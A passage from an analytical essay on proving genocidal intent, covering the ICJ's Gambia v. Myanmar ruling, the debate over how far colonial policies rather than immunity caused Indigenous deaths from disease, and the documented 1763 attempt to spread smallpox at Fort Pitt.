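Before the judgment, the human rights lawyer Kenneth Roth argued in *The challenge of proving genocide* that Myanmar's army executed some 10,000 Rohingya to make 730,000 others flee, so that genocide was its means of deportation. Many colonial massacres could fit this description if settlers killed some of a people to frighten the rest off the land. But such killing counts as genocide only if the killers intended to destroy a substantial part of the group, and a massacre meant to cause flight may be too small. The Court instead rejected displacement as an explanation of the whole campaign and found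 an intent to destroy the Rohingya population of northern Rakhine.

### Foreseen death and the failed claim about conditions of life

The Court found three of the five acts listed in Article II: killing, serious bodily or mental harm, and measures to prevent births. It took a broad view of the general intent required for killing. According to Aceris Law, the Court reasoned that a killing is intentional if the perpetrator means to cause death or knows that death is a likely consequence. Foreseeing death can therefore be enough for this part of the crime.

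"Likely" is a lower threshold than the practical certainty that the *Model Penal Code* requires for knowledge of a result. It is also hard to reconcile with the Katanga judgment, in which the International Criminal Court's trial judges excluded awareness of a mere likelihood. An essay in Just Security's collection *Gambia v. Myanmar* had urged the Court to include *dolus eventualis* explicitly. The formula Aceris Law reports includes much of what that term covers, though it does not mention accepting the death and does not obviously extend to a death that the perpetrator thinks possible but unlikely. On this standard, the official in version (b) has the general intent for killing, and so does the official in version (c) if he thinks deaths are likely, but neither has the specific intent.

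A killing does not have to break the laws of war to count under Article II, as Milanovic notes. Compliance with those laws may still be evidence about what the perpetrator intended.

The Gambia's claim under Article II(c), on destructive conditions of life, failed. It relied on restrictions on movement, food and medical care. According to *Myanmar Genocide Ruling Challenges Israel’s Defence of Its War in Gaza* (2026), the judges held that the evidence did not show conditions capable, over time, of killing a substantial part of the group. Like the judges in Brđanin, they considered the conditions' likely effects. A claimant in a colonial case might meet this requirement more easily, since disease and hunger together killed large parts of many peoples, but would still have to prove specific intent.

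The finding on serious harm is relevant to forced marches. The judges held that the circumstances of displacement can cause such harm, including separation from family, a dangerous journey, the burning of homes and the impossibility of return, though they did not treat displacement as sufficient in itself. A removal could therefore meet this part of the definition through the harm it did to survivors, even if no one proved how many people died.

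The Court also seems to have relaxed what it means by destroying a group. Before the judgment, Deen-Racsmány (2026) wrote in *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the nature of genocidal “Intent to Destroy”* that the Court had followed the criminal tribunals in requiring an intent to destroy the group physically or biologically, and she urged it to reconsider. Aceris Law reports that the Court explained in the judgment that destruction can extend beyond killing or physically injuring members, and gave serious mental harm and the forcible transfer of children as examples. The Court kept this reading within the five listed acts, so the destruction of cultural heritage alone is still not genocide. Milanovic sees "a bit of interpretative loosening" here but no new definition.

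A state can breach the Convention without intending genocide itself if it fails to prevent genocide by others. Akin reports that this duty arises once the state knows, or should normally have known, of a serious risk of genocide. This is close to a negligence standard. But the risk must be that someone will commit genocide, so an official who negligently lets an epidemic spread does not breach the duty if nobody intends to destroy the victims.

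### The dissents and the critics

The six dissenting judges accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but thought that expulsion and collective punishment remained reasonable explanations. They also thought the majority had weakened the standard of proof by accumulating contextual material. JNS's *The International Court of Justice just redefined ‘genocide’*, an opinion column hostile to the ruling, quotes them as calling the new approach "so indeterminate that it borders on arbitrariness".

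The complaint about context has some force. Discriminatory laws and hate speech show hostility, but a government that wants to expel a minority is likely to be hostile to it as well, so more such evidence does little to show whether the government aimed to expel the group or destroy it. Attacks on people who are fleeing are more telling, because an aim of expulsion explains them badly. Collective punishment is harder to rule out as an explanation. The majority assumes that judges can tell how much violence punishment "requires", but soldiers bent on revenge may go far beyond that amount without intending to destroy a people.

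Prospect replies that the dissenters' demands would make intent impossible to prove by circumstantial evidence, and that a high threshold "should never reach the ceiling". This is probably too strong as a criticism of the rule itself, since the Court found in 2007 that the killings at Srebrenica were genocide. It is a fairer criticism of any reading of the rule that lets a state avoid a finding of genocidal intent by suggesting an aim, such as vengeance, that fits almost any atrocity.

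Milanovic and the Israeli law professor Yuval Shany both say that the Court kept the strict test of inference, and think that it looked at the evidence more broadly than before. Milanovic finds some validity in the dissenters' charge that the majority kept to the earlier case law in form while undermining it in practice, but he considers the majority's approach "legitimate on the whole". Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that it has become hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that this blurring will not necessarily strengthen the Convention's protections.

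Shany told Jeremy Sharon, in *ICJ Rohingya ruling will ‘muddy waters on what genocide is’*, that the decision may have been just, since the atrocities against the Rohingya might qualify as genocide, but that the judges brought in too many ambiguous factors. In JTA's *Israel ‘should be concerned’ by Myanmar ICJ genocide ruling, legal experts say*, he says outcomes will be much less predictable now that a court may weigh the whole record. Much of the commentary on both sides concerns the implications for South Africa's pending case against Israel over the war in Gaza. The Myanmar judgment does not decide that case, because the Court's rulings bind only the parties to each case.

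The broader approach would let a claimant in a colonial case use earlier massacres, unequal laws and officials' language as evidence of intent. The dissenters' worry would be serious in such a case, because colonial governments often discriminated against people they wanted to tax, convert or employ, and so presumably wanted to keep alive.

### People shot in flight, and an epidemic after a land seizure

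Suppose that the thousand people in the camp run for the border when the soldiers arrive, and the soldiers shoot them as they run. The official had the grazing land as soon as they left, so a wish for land does not explain the shooting. If the soldiers fired only one volley at one river crossing, they might have panicked or mistaken the people for fighters. Those explanations would become hard to believe if the soldiers fired at every crossing for weeks and killed small children while their officers watched and gave no order to stop. The official might still say that he meant to punish the people or frighten them out of returning. To reject that defence, a court would have to rely on the scale and methods of the killing, as the majority did in the case of Myanmar.

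Suppose that settlers seize the land and the people move to the next valley, where smallpox breaks out six weeks later and kills six hundred of them. The deaths would look much the same whether the official arranged for the infection, foresaw it and carried on because he did not care, or never thought of disease at all. They would also look much the same if the virus had come from elsewhere, with a trader he had never met.

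The death toll is proportionally far higher than Myanmar's but is much weaker evidence of intent. Soldiers have to aim at each victim or at the house he is in, so the number and choice of victims are evidence of what the soldiers wanted. A virus spreads without anyone choosing whom it infects. Nearby settlers may stay healthy only because they had smallpox as children and became immune, though this can look like selective targeting.

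The official's general intent is also easier to prove than his specific intent. If he knew that deaths were likely and caused them, he may have killed intentionally by the Court's standard. But the seizure of the land can be explained without any wish to destroy the people, so the Court could still infer that he took it and did not care what followed. The ruling on coexisting aims prevents him from using his wish for land as a complete defence, but it does not rule out that inference.

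Further evidence could narrow the possibilities:

| Evidence | What it would make hard to believe | What it could leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An order to expose the people to smallpox | That the disease arrived by chance | An attempt to weaken a few fighters |
| A doctor's warning that the official believed | That he was unaware of the danger | Indifference to the deaths |
| Treatment for sick settlers and none for the people in the valley | That no treatment was available | Indifference, or a wish to save money |
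| The same measures elsewhere after a first epidemic | That he had misjudged the risk | Indifference to deaths he now expected |
| Guards who turn away food and a volunteer doctor | That he was merely indifferent | A quarantine to protect the settlers |

Daily Maverick lists persistence despite known consequences among the signs from which courts infer intent. In an epidemic, persistence alone is weak evidence of purpose, because the official in version (b) would also persist.

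The most useful evidence would show that an official spent effort or gave something up to make deaths more likely, because an indifferent official has no reason to do so. For example, an official who already holds the land might send soldiers to keep out a mission that offers to feed and vaccinate the survivors at its own expense. If the soldiers admit traders, quarantine cannot be the reason. He may want the survivors too weak to reclaim the land, but if he wants them to die so that they cannot return, he intends their destruction as a means of keeping it. A letter in which he says this would settle the matter. Without one, a court would need evidence of enough such acts by people with authority over the valley to make every innocent or merely callous explanation unreasonable.

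Gaps in the record would not always help a claimant. The judges drew inferences more freely against Myanmar because it had shut investigators out and had not properly investigated matters within its own knowledge. They would have similar grounds for drawing inferences against a governor who burned his letters about the valley or forbade a doctor to report on it. They would not have those grounds if his papers had rotted in a damp archive a century later, because that loss is no evidence that he wanted to hide anything.

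## What colonisers could foresee, and what their policies caused

An official whose settlers took land could argue that smallpox would have killed its inhabitants wherever they lived. If he is right, he did not cause their deaths, and what he expected matters much less. Historians have disputed since the 1970s how far this argument holds for the Americas.

### Crosby's virgin-soil argument

The historian Alfred Crosby gave the virgin-soil theory its modern form in a 1976 article. He described the populations in such epidemics as "immunologically almost defenseless". Kracht's (2015) review of *Cherokee Medicine, Colonial Germs* quotes Crosby's image of lighted matches dropping into tinder. In its simplest form, the theory implies that most of the dead would have died even if the newcomers had treated them well.

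Jones (2003) points out in *Virgin Soils Revisited* that Crosby himself played down the idea of a genetic weakness and stressed malnutrition, the lack of childhood exposure and the chaos that colonisation brought. Later writers often kept only the phrase "no immunity". The historian Colin Calloway wrote that Native Americans were "doomed to die", and Jared Diamond's bestseller *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) took the thesis to a wide public. Some have drawn a moral from it, including the economist Thomas Sowell, whom Jones quotes as calling the unwitting spread of disease "morally neutral".

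"No immunity" can mean that people lacked protective genes, that they had not caught the disease as children, or that hunger and exhaustion had weakened their immune systems. Colonists could cause only the hunger and exhaustion. Jones complains that writers who blur these meanings avoid the question of responsibility.

### What immunology supports

Jones accepts that European diseases killed a great many Indigenous people, and that these people had not been exposed to the diseases before. He questions how much of the death toll that lack of exposure explains.

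A person who survives smallpox or measles keeps antibodies and is unlikely to catch the same disease again. In early modern Europe most people caught both as children, when the illness is often milder and immune adults can nurse them. Where a disease is new, everyone may fall ill at once. Iceland had too few people to keep smallpox in circulation, and when the disease returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed about 18,000 of some 50,000 inhabitants in a single year. The Icelanders were Europeans, and nobody was conquering them. Their case is good evidence for Crosby's view because it suggests that smallpox can kill a third of a population without recent exposure, even when colonists play no part.

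But only some viral infections give this kind of protection. Influenza changes and can reinfect people, and people can get pneumonia and diarrhoea repeatedly. Jones thinks these less conspicuous illnesses may have been the main killers, in which case Europeans' earlier exposure would have given them little advantage.

There is less evidence for a genetic weakness. In 1968 the geneticist James Neel studied the first measles outbreak among isolated Yanomami communities in Venezuela and Brazil. Many people died, but he found no sign of an innate susceptibility. The immunologist Francis Black later found that Amazonian peoples responded normally to measles and to several vaccines. Black suspected instead that measles, which can adapt to its host's immune system, may do more damage when the next host is genetically similar. Indigenous Americans vary less than other populations in some of the relevant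 genes. Jones considers this plausible but speculative as an explanation of past epidemics. He also doubts that Europeans had time to evolve much resistance, since smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century. He thinks five hundred years of intermarriage may have made the question impossible to settle.

### How hunger, displacement and overwork kill the sick

Protein deficiency weakens the body's defences against infection, and vitamin A deficiency makes measles deadlier. Fever raises a patient's need for food and takes away the appetite, so each illness leaves a hungry person less able to survive the next. If a whole village is sick, nobody can fetch water, cook or tend the fields. Survivors who miss the planting season go into the following winter short of food.

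Colonists made all of this worse when they took land, food or workers. The Spanish demanded food and labour from the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest during drought and famine. People driven from their homes carried infections and crowded together wherever they stopped. Overwork and grief add to the physical stress, though Jones has less exact evidence for their effects than for those of hunger. The same pressures lower the birth rate, which slows the population's recovery without adding to the deaths.

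Bad conditions could also kill people whose ancestors had lived with these diseases for centuries. Smallpox killed nearly 40 per cent of the Union soldiers who caught it in the American Civil War. Measles killed more than 20 per cent of infected soldiers in that war, and 40 per cent during the siege of Paris in 1870 and 1871.

Jones's other main evidence is that losses varied enormously. On the coast of Peru the population fell by 98 per cent after contact, to one fifty-eighth of its earlier size. In the Peruvian highlands it fell by 71 per cent, to less than a third. Jones thinks social conditions explain most of this variation. Altitude complicates the inference, because lowland peoples often carried more parasites and remote mountain valleys could escape some epidemics. A comparison he takes from Stephen Kunitz is more persuasive. Hawaiians and Samoans are similar peoples who met similar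 colonisers, but the Hawaiians suffered more. Kunitz attributes this to different patterns of land seizure.

### The case studies in *Beyond Germs*

*Beyond germs* (Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund, 2015) tests the virgin-soil thesis against particular regions of North America. According to *Devastation beyond germs* (Decker, 2017), the book's central argument is that disease played a role in depopulation but was not necessarily the dominant factor. Clark Spencer Larsen examines the Spanish missions of Florida and blames "structural violence", meaning institutions and policies that harm people without anyone striking them. Debra Martin argues that colonists' practices in the Southwest threatened Native communities more than epidemics did, and calls the result "creeping genocide". Kathleen Hull shows how communities in California helped their members survive outside colonial institutions. George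 Milner warns that researchers have mistaken the departure of some groups for their extinction, when those groups were moving with the seasons or leaving after a crop failure.

Paul Kelton's work on the Cherokees shows most clearly how a colonial policy could affect an epidemic. The Cherokees had a seven-day smallpox ceremony during which villages cut themselves off from outsiders, and they avoided places where they knew the disease to be, such as the port of Charles Town. War made these precautions impossible. Diepenbrock (2015), in *Book details misconceptions about smallpox's role in Native depopulation*, reports Kelton's finding that a British army burned every village of the Lower Towns in June 1760, and that the refugees took smallpox to the Middle Towns. In 1761 the British destroyed most of the Middle Towns too, and new refugees spread the disease further. Crowding and famine then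 made it deadlier. According to Kracht, the Cherokee population still grew between 1721 and 1824 despite the constant threat of smallpox, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the disease doomed everyone it reached.

Tai Edwards and Kelton generalised the point in *Germs, Genocides, and America's Indigenous Peoples* (2020). They argue that "colonizers bear responsibility for creating conditions that made natives vulnerable to infection" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Genocide of indigenous peoples*), and add that those conditions raised mortality and hindered recovery. The responsibility they describe starts from causation, so each official's state of mind would still have to be shown.

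Decker finds the book convincing on the whole, though she thinks it needed demographers, Native scholars and experts on infectious disease among its contributors. Its evidence is largely qualitative, so it can show that war and forced labour killed people and increased deaths from disease, but it seldom shows how many died.

### What survives of the older view

Many people died before any colonist had changed the conditions they lived in. Smallpox came to Mexico with the Spanish and reached the Inca empire before Francisco Pizarro did. It travelled along Indigenous trade routes, through communities that still had their land and their own rulers. Hunger and forced labour under colonial rule cannot explain those deaths. Earlier hunger may still have contributed, since skeletons show that many people in the farming societies of Mexico and the Andes were malnourished before the Spanish arrived.

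Even Jones, the thesis's best-known critic, says that infectious disease must have had a dominant role because so many accounts describe appalling epidemics. He stresses that death rates varied, but the highland Peruvians, who did comparatively well, still lost seven people in ten. A shared biological vulnerability could explain such high losses among the least affected, but so could shared hunger and upheaval. He calls both positions defensible.

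Some popular evidence for the older view is weaker than it looks. The Texas Observer (2002) says that Hernando de Soto's soldiers found densely settled country in the Southeast around 1540, and that epidemics had left the region virtually vacant by 1700. Two observations 160 years apart do not show when people died or what killed them. The region was also not empty. The Cherokees lived there, and they have no recorded smallpox epidemic before the one that spread through the Southeast from 1696 to 1700.

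The critics' case has a similar weakness, because most of their detailed examples come from North America, where only a small share of the hemisphere's people lived in 1492, and many date from the eighteenth century or later. The Cherokees could quarantine themselves partly because they knew what smallpox was, knowledge that people in an Andean town in the 1520s lacked.

Crosby's account therefore better explains outbreaks that preceded conquest, while the critics' account better explains later epidemics. Ostler (2020), in *Disease Has Never Been Just Disease for Native Americans*, excerpted on the website Bunk, argues that virgin-soil epidemics were less common than scholars once thought and that diseases struck Native communities repeatedly for centuries after contact. The Osage, for example, had been trading with Europeans for generations when the United States confined them to a shrinking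 part of the plains. The Kansas Historical Society's *Osage* reports that scurvy, measles and typhoid killed more than half of their children in 1852. Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, so inadequate food caused at least some of these deaths.

Ostler credits Crosby's thesis with countering an earlier belief that Native peoples declined because they were racially inferior. History News Network's *How Bad History Feeds Far-Right Fantasies* quotes Kelton's view that the thesis "was not crafted as an apology for the colonizers". Kelton would keep it as a partial explanation.

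### What people knew, and when

Nobody in 1492 could have predicted the collapse, because Europeans did not know that the peoples of the Americas had never had smallpox. But they knew that some diseases spread by contact. Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began to isolate travellers from plague areas in 1377, about five centuries before scientists established that germs cause disease.

Within two generations of Columbus's voyage, Spanish officials had ample warning that mass death followed contact. In 1552 the friar Bartolomé de Las Casas published his account of how the people of Santo Domingo had vanished, and he blamed Spanish killing and cruelty. Around 1577 the dean of the cathedral in Guatemala attributed the deaths there to the secret judgments of God.

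English colonists had their own evidence of depopulation early in the seventeenth century. John Smith found the New England coast well populated in 1614, but five years later Thomas Dermer found old settlements "utterly void". Jones notes that some of the inhabitants may have moved inland, but Smith wrote in 1631 that God seemed to have provided the country for the English by "destroying the natives by the plague". Others blamed the victims, as Edward Winslow did when he attributed disease among the Massachusett to their living in swamps.

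By 1640 at least one missionary had connected the deaths with the missionaries' visits. Jérôme Lalemant, a Jesuit among the Hurons, wrote that deaths were most common where the missionaries were most welcome and had baptised the most people. He did not know how the infection spread, but he knew enough to expect that another visit might bring it.

Variolation, the deliberate infection of a healthy person with smallpox matter, gave colonists a way to reduce the danger of smallpox after doctors in Boston and London first tried it in 1721. Aacimotaatiiyankwi's *Thoughts on COVID Neehseehpineenki ‘COVID-19’ and Past Epidemics* (2020), from a Miami community history site, describes how the practice came from Asia and reached New England through enslaved West Africans and Britain through Turkish sources. Variolation usually produced a milder illness, but some patients died, and anyone who underwent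 it could infect others, so a careless campaign could start an epidemic. Native leaders used it too. The physician Benjamin Rush variolated the Miami leader Mihšihkinaahkwa (Little Turtle), whose party took live smallpox matter home to protect others.

In 1796 Edward Jenner showed that cowpox could protect against smallpox. Vaccination was much safer than inoculation with smallpox itself, because cowpox is mild and a vaccinated person cannot give anyone smallpox. The Cherokees readily adopted it in the early 1800s. From then on, an official who could obtain vaccine had a reasonably safe way to prevent smallpox deaths. But vaccine could be hard to obtain because it lost its strength on long journeys, and it did nothing against measles, cholera or influenza.

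### Foreseeing disease and foreseeing one's own effect on it

An official could expect an epidemic without expecting his own policy to make it worse. Smith's remark of 1631 shows that he knew the people were dying, but not that he thought English settlement would raise the number of deaths. To prove that an official was reckless about the deaths his order added, a historian needs evidence that he saw the connection between them. If he should have seen it but did not, he was negligent.

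An official who burns a town's grain before winter may not know that measles is coming, but he almost certainly knows that starving people will be less able to survive whatever illness comes.

This second kind of foresight needed no medical theory, because Europeans had seen for centuries in besieged cities and army camps that hungry, cold and crowded people die in great numbers. W. Squire, who studied the measles epidemic in Fiji in 1875, blamed conditions, especially "want of nourishment and care", and saw no need to suppose any racial susceptibility. Organisers of removals also seem to have expected sickness. A physician accompanied the Miami when the United States removed them to Kansas in 1846, but illness was continual and at least five children died on the way.

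Theories could also obscure this knowledge. In the late nineteenth century many doctors and officials believed that Native Americans died because their race resisted disease poorly. In 1892 A. B. Holder wrote of Crow patients who died of illnesses that "any stout white man" would have thrown off. An official who sincerely shared that belief might have thought that rations and shelter would make no difference. His sincerity would count against a finding of recklessness. It would be a weak defence against a charge of negligence, given what Squire and others had already observed, and weaker still if he fed and nursed his own soldiers when they fell ill.

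An order that deprives people of food and houses can be worse if the official who gives it expects an epidemic. If he believes smallpox is coming, he has more reason to leave people both, and less excuse for not considering what will happen to them without either.

### How many deaths a policy causes

To work out how many deaths a policy caused, a historian would need to know how many people would have died without it. In an invented example, smallpox infects 600 of a valley's 1,000 people. If the people keep their homes and food and can nurse one another, 30 per cent of those infected die, or 180 people. If soldiers expel them, the same 600 fall ill but 50 per cent die, or 300 people. The expulsion therefore causes 120 of the 300 deaths, or 40 per cent.

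If the expulsion saved no one, the official caused 120 whole deaths, though nobody can identify the victims. Each of the 300 had a 40 per cent chance of being among those who would otherwise have lived, but this does not mean that he caused only two-fifths of a death in each case.

The result depends heavily on what would have happened without the expulsion. In each row below, 300 people die after it.

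| If soldiers had not expelled them | Deaths expected | Deaths due to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 600 infected, 30 per cent of cases fatal | 180 | 120 (40 per cent) |
| 600 infected, 40 per cent of cases fatal | 240 | 60 (20 per cent) |
| 400 infected because villages isolate themselves, 30 per cent of cases fatal | 120 | 180 (60 per cent) |
| Nobody infected because the soldiers brought the virus | 0 | 300 (100 per cent) |

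Historians disagree about the fatality rate. Kracht gives about 30 per cent for the most common form of smallpox and reports that Kelton puts it at 40, and that difference alone halves the policy's share. The Cherokee quarantines show why the number infected also matters. If war prevents people from isolating themselves, a comparison of fatality rates alone will leave out the extra infections.

Historians rarely know these rates. The death rate without the policy is always an estimate, because the same people cannot be both expelled and left alone. Historians have to base it on another community, which may have been younger, better fed or partly immune. Nearby settlers are a particularly bad comparison if many had smallpox as children.

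The rate after the policy is often uncertain too. Colonial records seldom give the number of people infected, and an observer who counted only the survivors could mistake those who had fled for the dead. In *Beyond Germs*, Alan Swedlund judges the historical reports on New England inadequate for rigorous conclusions about population size. Some reported epidemics may not have happened at all. Kelton found no contemporary mention of the smallpox epidemic that historians long said struck the Cherokees in 1780 after they captured a boat of settlers. He traced the story to a Tennessee antiquarian writing in the 1850s. He did find ample evidence that American militias had invaded and burned the Cherokees' towns and crops.

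Historians can sometimes be confident that a policy raised the death toll without knowing by how much. The British army drove Cherokee families from their burned towns in 1760 while smallpox was spreading among them. This almost certainly caused additional deaths, but no surviving count shows how many of the sick would have recovered at home.

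## Smallpox at Fort Pitt in 1763

In 1763, three years after the British army burned the Cherokees' Lower Towns, people at Fort Pitt, a British fort in western Pennsylvania, deliberately tried to infect their enemies with smallpox. One of them recorded the attempt in his journal, and his trading firm later billed the army for the goods used. This is the best-documented use of smallpox as a weapon in eighteenth-century North America, but the documents are much better evidence of what the British intended than of what happened to the people they tried to infect.

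### The siege and the gift

In the spring of 1763 a loose alliance of Native nations, inspired by the Ottawa war leader Pontiac, attacked British posts around the Great Lakes and in the Ohio country. According to the University of Massachusetts' *Jeffrey Amherst and Smallpox Blankets*, one of their grievances was that General Jeffery Amherst, the British commander-in-chief in North America, had refused to continue the French practice of giving them supplies in return for friendship and help. On 29 May, Delaware, Shawnee and Mingo fighters began besieging Fort Pitt, in present-day Pittsburgh. Traders and settlers took refuge inside, and by late June the fort held 540 people, including 210 women and children.

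The historian Elizabeth Fenn has used the officers' papers to reconstruct what followed. On 16 June the fort's commander, a Swiss-born captain, Simeon Ecuyer, wrote to his superior in Philadelphia, Colonel Henry Bouquet. Ecuyer said he feared disease in such crowded quarters, that smallpox had already broken out, and that he had built a hospital for it under the bridge. Bouquet passed the news to Amherst in New York on 23 June.

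That same night two Delaware envoys, Turtle's Heart and Mamaltee, came to the fort and asked to talk. The next day they told the British that other posts had fallen and many more fighters were coming, and urged them to leave while they could. Ecuyer refused. The envoys asked for food and liquor for the journey home, and the British agreed. William Trent, a trader and militia captain in the fort, wrote in his journal (transcribed by the Historical Society of Pennsylvania as *William Trent's Journal, 1763*) that the British also gave them "two Blankets and a Handkerchief out of the Small Pox Hospital". He added, "I hope it will have the desired effect."

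The University of Massachusetts page dates this entry 24 May, before the siege had begun, but its place in the journal shows that it belongs to 24 June. *Journal of William Trent, 1763* mentions an 1892 edition that attributed the whole journal to Ecuyer. That is hard to believe, because the writer refers to "Captain Ecuyer" in the third person and reports that an arrow wounded him in the leg.

In August, Trent's firm, Levy, Trent and Company, sent the army a bill for goods supplied in June. It included £2 13s. 6d. for two blankets, a silk handkerchief and a linen one, to replace those taken from people in the hospital "to Convey the Smallpox to the Indians". Trent's journal mentions only one handkerchief. Ecuyer certified that the items "were had for the uses above mentioned". General Thomas Gage, who succeeded Amherst that year, approved the payment, with a note that the commanding officer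 had ordered the articles "for the use of the Service".

### The July letters

Amherst made his own suggestion about two weeks after the gift. *Jeffery Amherst and Henry Bouquet on using Smallpox as a Weapon* prints the exchange in order. In a memorandum sent with a letter of 7 July, Amherst asked whether Bouquet could contrive "to Send the Small Pox among those Disaffected Tribes of Indians". Bouquet, who was by then marching to relieve the fort, answered on 13 July that he would try to "inocculate" them (the ordinary word for variolation) with blankets, "taking care however not to get the disease myself". On 16 July Amherst approved the plan and told him to try every other method "that can serve to Extirpate this Execreble Race". Ten days later Bouquet promised that "all your Directions will be observed".

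The order of events suggests that Amherst did not order the gift, although many people believe he did. The printed edition of Bouquet's papers tentatively dates both of Amherst's undated memoranda 4 May, which would place them before the gift. Fenn rejects that date. Bouquet replied to the first memorandum in a postscript of 13 July, and Amherst replied to Bouquet in the second. Amherst could also hardly have ordered the gift in response to the outbreak, because Ecuyer's news of 16 June took a week to reach Philadelphia, and an order from New York would then have had to reach the fort by 24 June.

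Fenn allows that Amherst might have sent an earlier message, now lost, but she thinks it more likely that he and the people at Fort Pitt had the same idea independently. Bouquet does not seem to have known of the gift when he wrote on 13 July. Ecuyer had written to him on 26 June about the Delawares' visit, but his letter did not mention the blankets.

Bouquet reached the fort on 10 August, after a battle on the way. ExplorePAHistory's *Chapter Four* says his later letters do not show whether he acted on Amherst's suggestion, and Fenn found no record of a second attempt. The besiegers had largely withdrawn by the time he arrived, so he may have had little opportunity.

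### What each man intended

Trent's journal and his firm's bill together rule out an innocent explanation. Someone who had picked up hospital bedding by mistake would not have charged the army for conveying smallpox, so the purpose of the gift was to infect. Neither document mentions killing, but everyone on the frontier knew that smallpox was often fatal. A person who hoped for an outbreak among the besiegers must at least have expected some of them to die. If he was counting on those deaths to break the siege, then causing them was also his purpose.

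It is less clear who was responsible. Trent knew what the blankets were for and hoped they would work, but he wrote "we" without saying who had the idea or who handed them over. Kiger (2018), in *Did Colonists Give Infected Blankets to Native Americans as Biological Warfare?*, thinks Trent was probably the culprit. The bill is weak evidence for that, since a trading firm would have replaced the patients' bedding no matter who devised the plan.

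Ecuyer's certificate proves that he knew of the scheme by August and accepted it as a proper military expense. Gage's note suggests that Ecuyer also ordered it, but Gage was not at the fort and may have meant only that Ecuyer ordered the replacement goods. Still, Ecuyer commanded the post and had just refused the two envoys' demand, so it would be surprising if his subordinates had infected them without his consent. Gage only approved a payment afterward, so he cannot have helped to infect anyone, though he evidently read the bill and did not object.

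Amherst plainly wanted to spread smallpox. It is harder to tell whether he also had the specific intent that genocide requires. In his first memorandum he wanted to "Reduce" the hostile nations, which in a soldier's letter may mean only to subdue them. Nine days later he used a much stronger word, "Extirpate". Fenn quotes two more letters from that August. In one, Amherst wrote that the Indians' "Total Extirpation is scarce sufficient Attonement" for what they had done, and in the other he warned the "Whole Race" of measures that would put a stop to "their very being".

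Other passages point towards expulsion. The warning was conditional on the Indians carrying matters "much farther". The University of Massachusetts page also quotes a letter in which he wished there were no Indian settlement within a thousand miles of the colonies, and said that once he had punished the Indians he did not care how soon they moved away, which assumes some would survive. Bouquet, who wanted to hunt the Indians with dogs, wrote of a method that would "extirpate or remove that Vermine", and it is unclear whether he saw a difference between the two.

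The letters prove that Amherst wanted to kill many people by disease, and they are strong but not conclusive evidence that he would have welcomed the destruction of whole peoples. His anger at the Indians went beyond a general's feeling about an enemy, since he had fought the French for years and then governed the French inhabitants of Canada with some consideration. Bouquet shared Amherst's contempt for the Indians and agreed to the plan, but his agreement does not show that he carried it out.

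### Whether the blankets infected anyone

Smallpox usually passed from a sick person's breath to someone nearby, but cloth could also carry it. The virus survived in dried saliva and in fluid from the sores, and a person who shook out a contaminated blanket could breathe it in. Fenn cites twentieth-century outbreaks among laundry workers who had handled hospital linen far from the hospital. The virus could survive in scabs at room temperature for years.

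The blankets could have spread smallpox, but the British had chosen a poor method, because a virus that survives on a blanket may not infect the next person who uses it. Scabs were probably the least infectious material a patient shed, since dried matter encased the virus. According to a medical assessment quoted in *Siege of Fort Pitt*, doctors have considered infection from objects inefficient compared with infection from droplets.

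The historian Philip Ranlet, who examined the episode in *The British, the Indians, and smallpox* (2000), believes the plan failed. He told Kiger that the infection on the blankets was apparently old, that the Indians had just had smallpox and anyone susceptible had already caught it, and that Trent would have boasted in his journal if it had succeeded.

The infection was probably recent. Ecuyer reported the outbreak and the new hospital only eight days before the gift, so patients had probably used the bedding that month. The claim about immunity also goes too far. Some people around the fort must still have been susceptible if, as several witnesses said, smallpox went on killing Delawares and Shawnees into 1764. Trent's silence is some evidence, but he was confined to the fort and could see little of what happened in the Delaware towns.

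He did see the envoys again. The journal for 22 July, 28 days after the gift, lists Turtle's Heart and a "Mamaulter", evidently Mamaltee, among the Delawares who crossed the river to talk. By Fenn's account of the disease, someone infected on 24 June would have fallen ill around 6 July and developed a rash three or four days later. That person would still have been losing scabs on 22 July. The journal mentions no sign of illness. The men may have had smallpox before, or the blankets may have infected neither of them. They could still have passed the blankets on to someone else.

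Fenn's evidence that the gift had an effect is circumstantial. A severe epidemic struck the nations around the fort at about the same time, and she calls the timing "uncanny". The fullest early report comes from Gershom Hicks, who had been a captive of the Shawnees and Delawares since May 1763 and reached Fort Pitt in April 1764. He said that smallpox had been raging among the Indians "since last spring" and had killed 30 or 40 Mingoes, as many Delawares and some Shawnees. In September 1764 Colonel Andrew Lewis wrote from Virginia that the Shawnees were dying very fast of it. In 1765 the Delaware leader Killibuck said that more than a year earlier the Shawnees had lost 149 men, besides women and children, to "Sickness" in three months. He mentioned smallpox by name only when describing further deaths the following summer, so the 149 may have died of something else.

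Historians disagree about Hicks's phrase "since last spring". Bernhard Knollenberg argued in 1954 that the epidemic must have begun before the gift. Fenn replies that Hicks was speaking loosely, and that June might count as spring in the hills of western Pennsylvania. The incubation period supports Knollenberg. If the blankets infected someone on the day of the gift, symptoms would not have appeared until July, and an epidemic would have taken longer to spread widely. But Hicks may have misremembered. He is also not an ideal witness, because he withdrew much of his testimony five days later under pressure from the fort's officials, though the part he withdrew concerned the Indians' plans for war.

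The epidemic had at least one other likely source. John M'Cullough, a fifteen-year-old captive, reported that the disease took hold after fighters attacked some settlers on the Juniata River who were sick with smallpox. Such an attack would have brought several people into close contact with patients at once, which is much more likely to spread smallpox than a blanket is. Paul Kelton, the historian of the Cherokee epidemics, told Kiger that smallpox was circulating in the area and that the Indians could have caught it by other means. Fenn thinks the epidemic may well have had several sources and does not claim that anyone can prove the British caused it.

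Kelton's doubt therefore seems better founded than Ranlet's confidence that the plan failed. The Delawares' later visit is good evidence that the gift did not make the envoys seriously ill, and Hicks and M'Cullough give reasons to think that the epidemic began elsewhere. But the blankets could still have infected a few people while the epidemic was already spreading.

### What eighteenth-century soldiers thought permissible

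People in the colonies knew that smallpox could spread from a patient's belongings as well as from the patient. In 1775 New York's revolutionary congress returned blankets and sheets that an overzealous supporter had taken from British stores, because it feared they would infect the American army.

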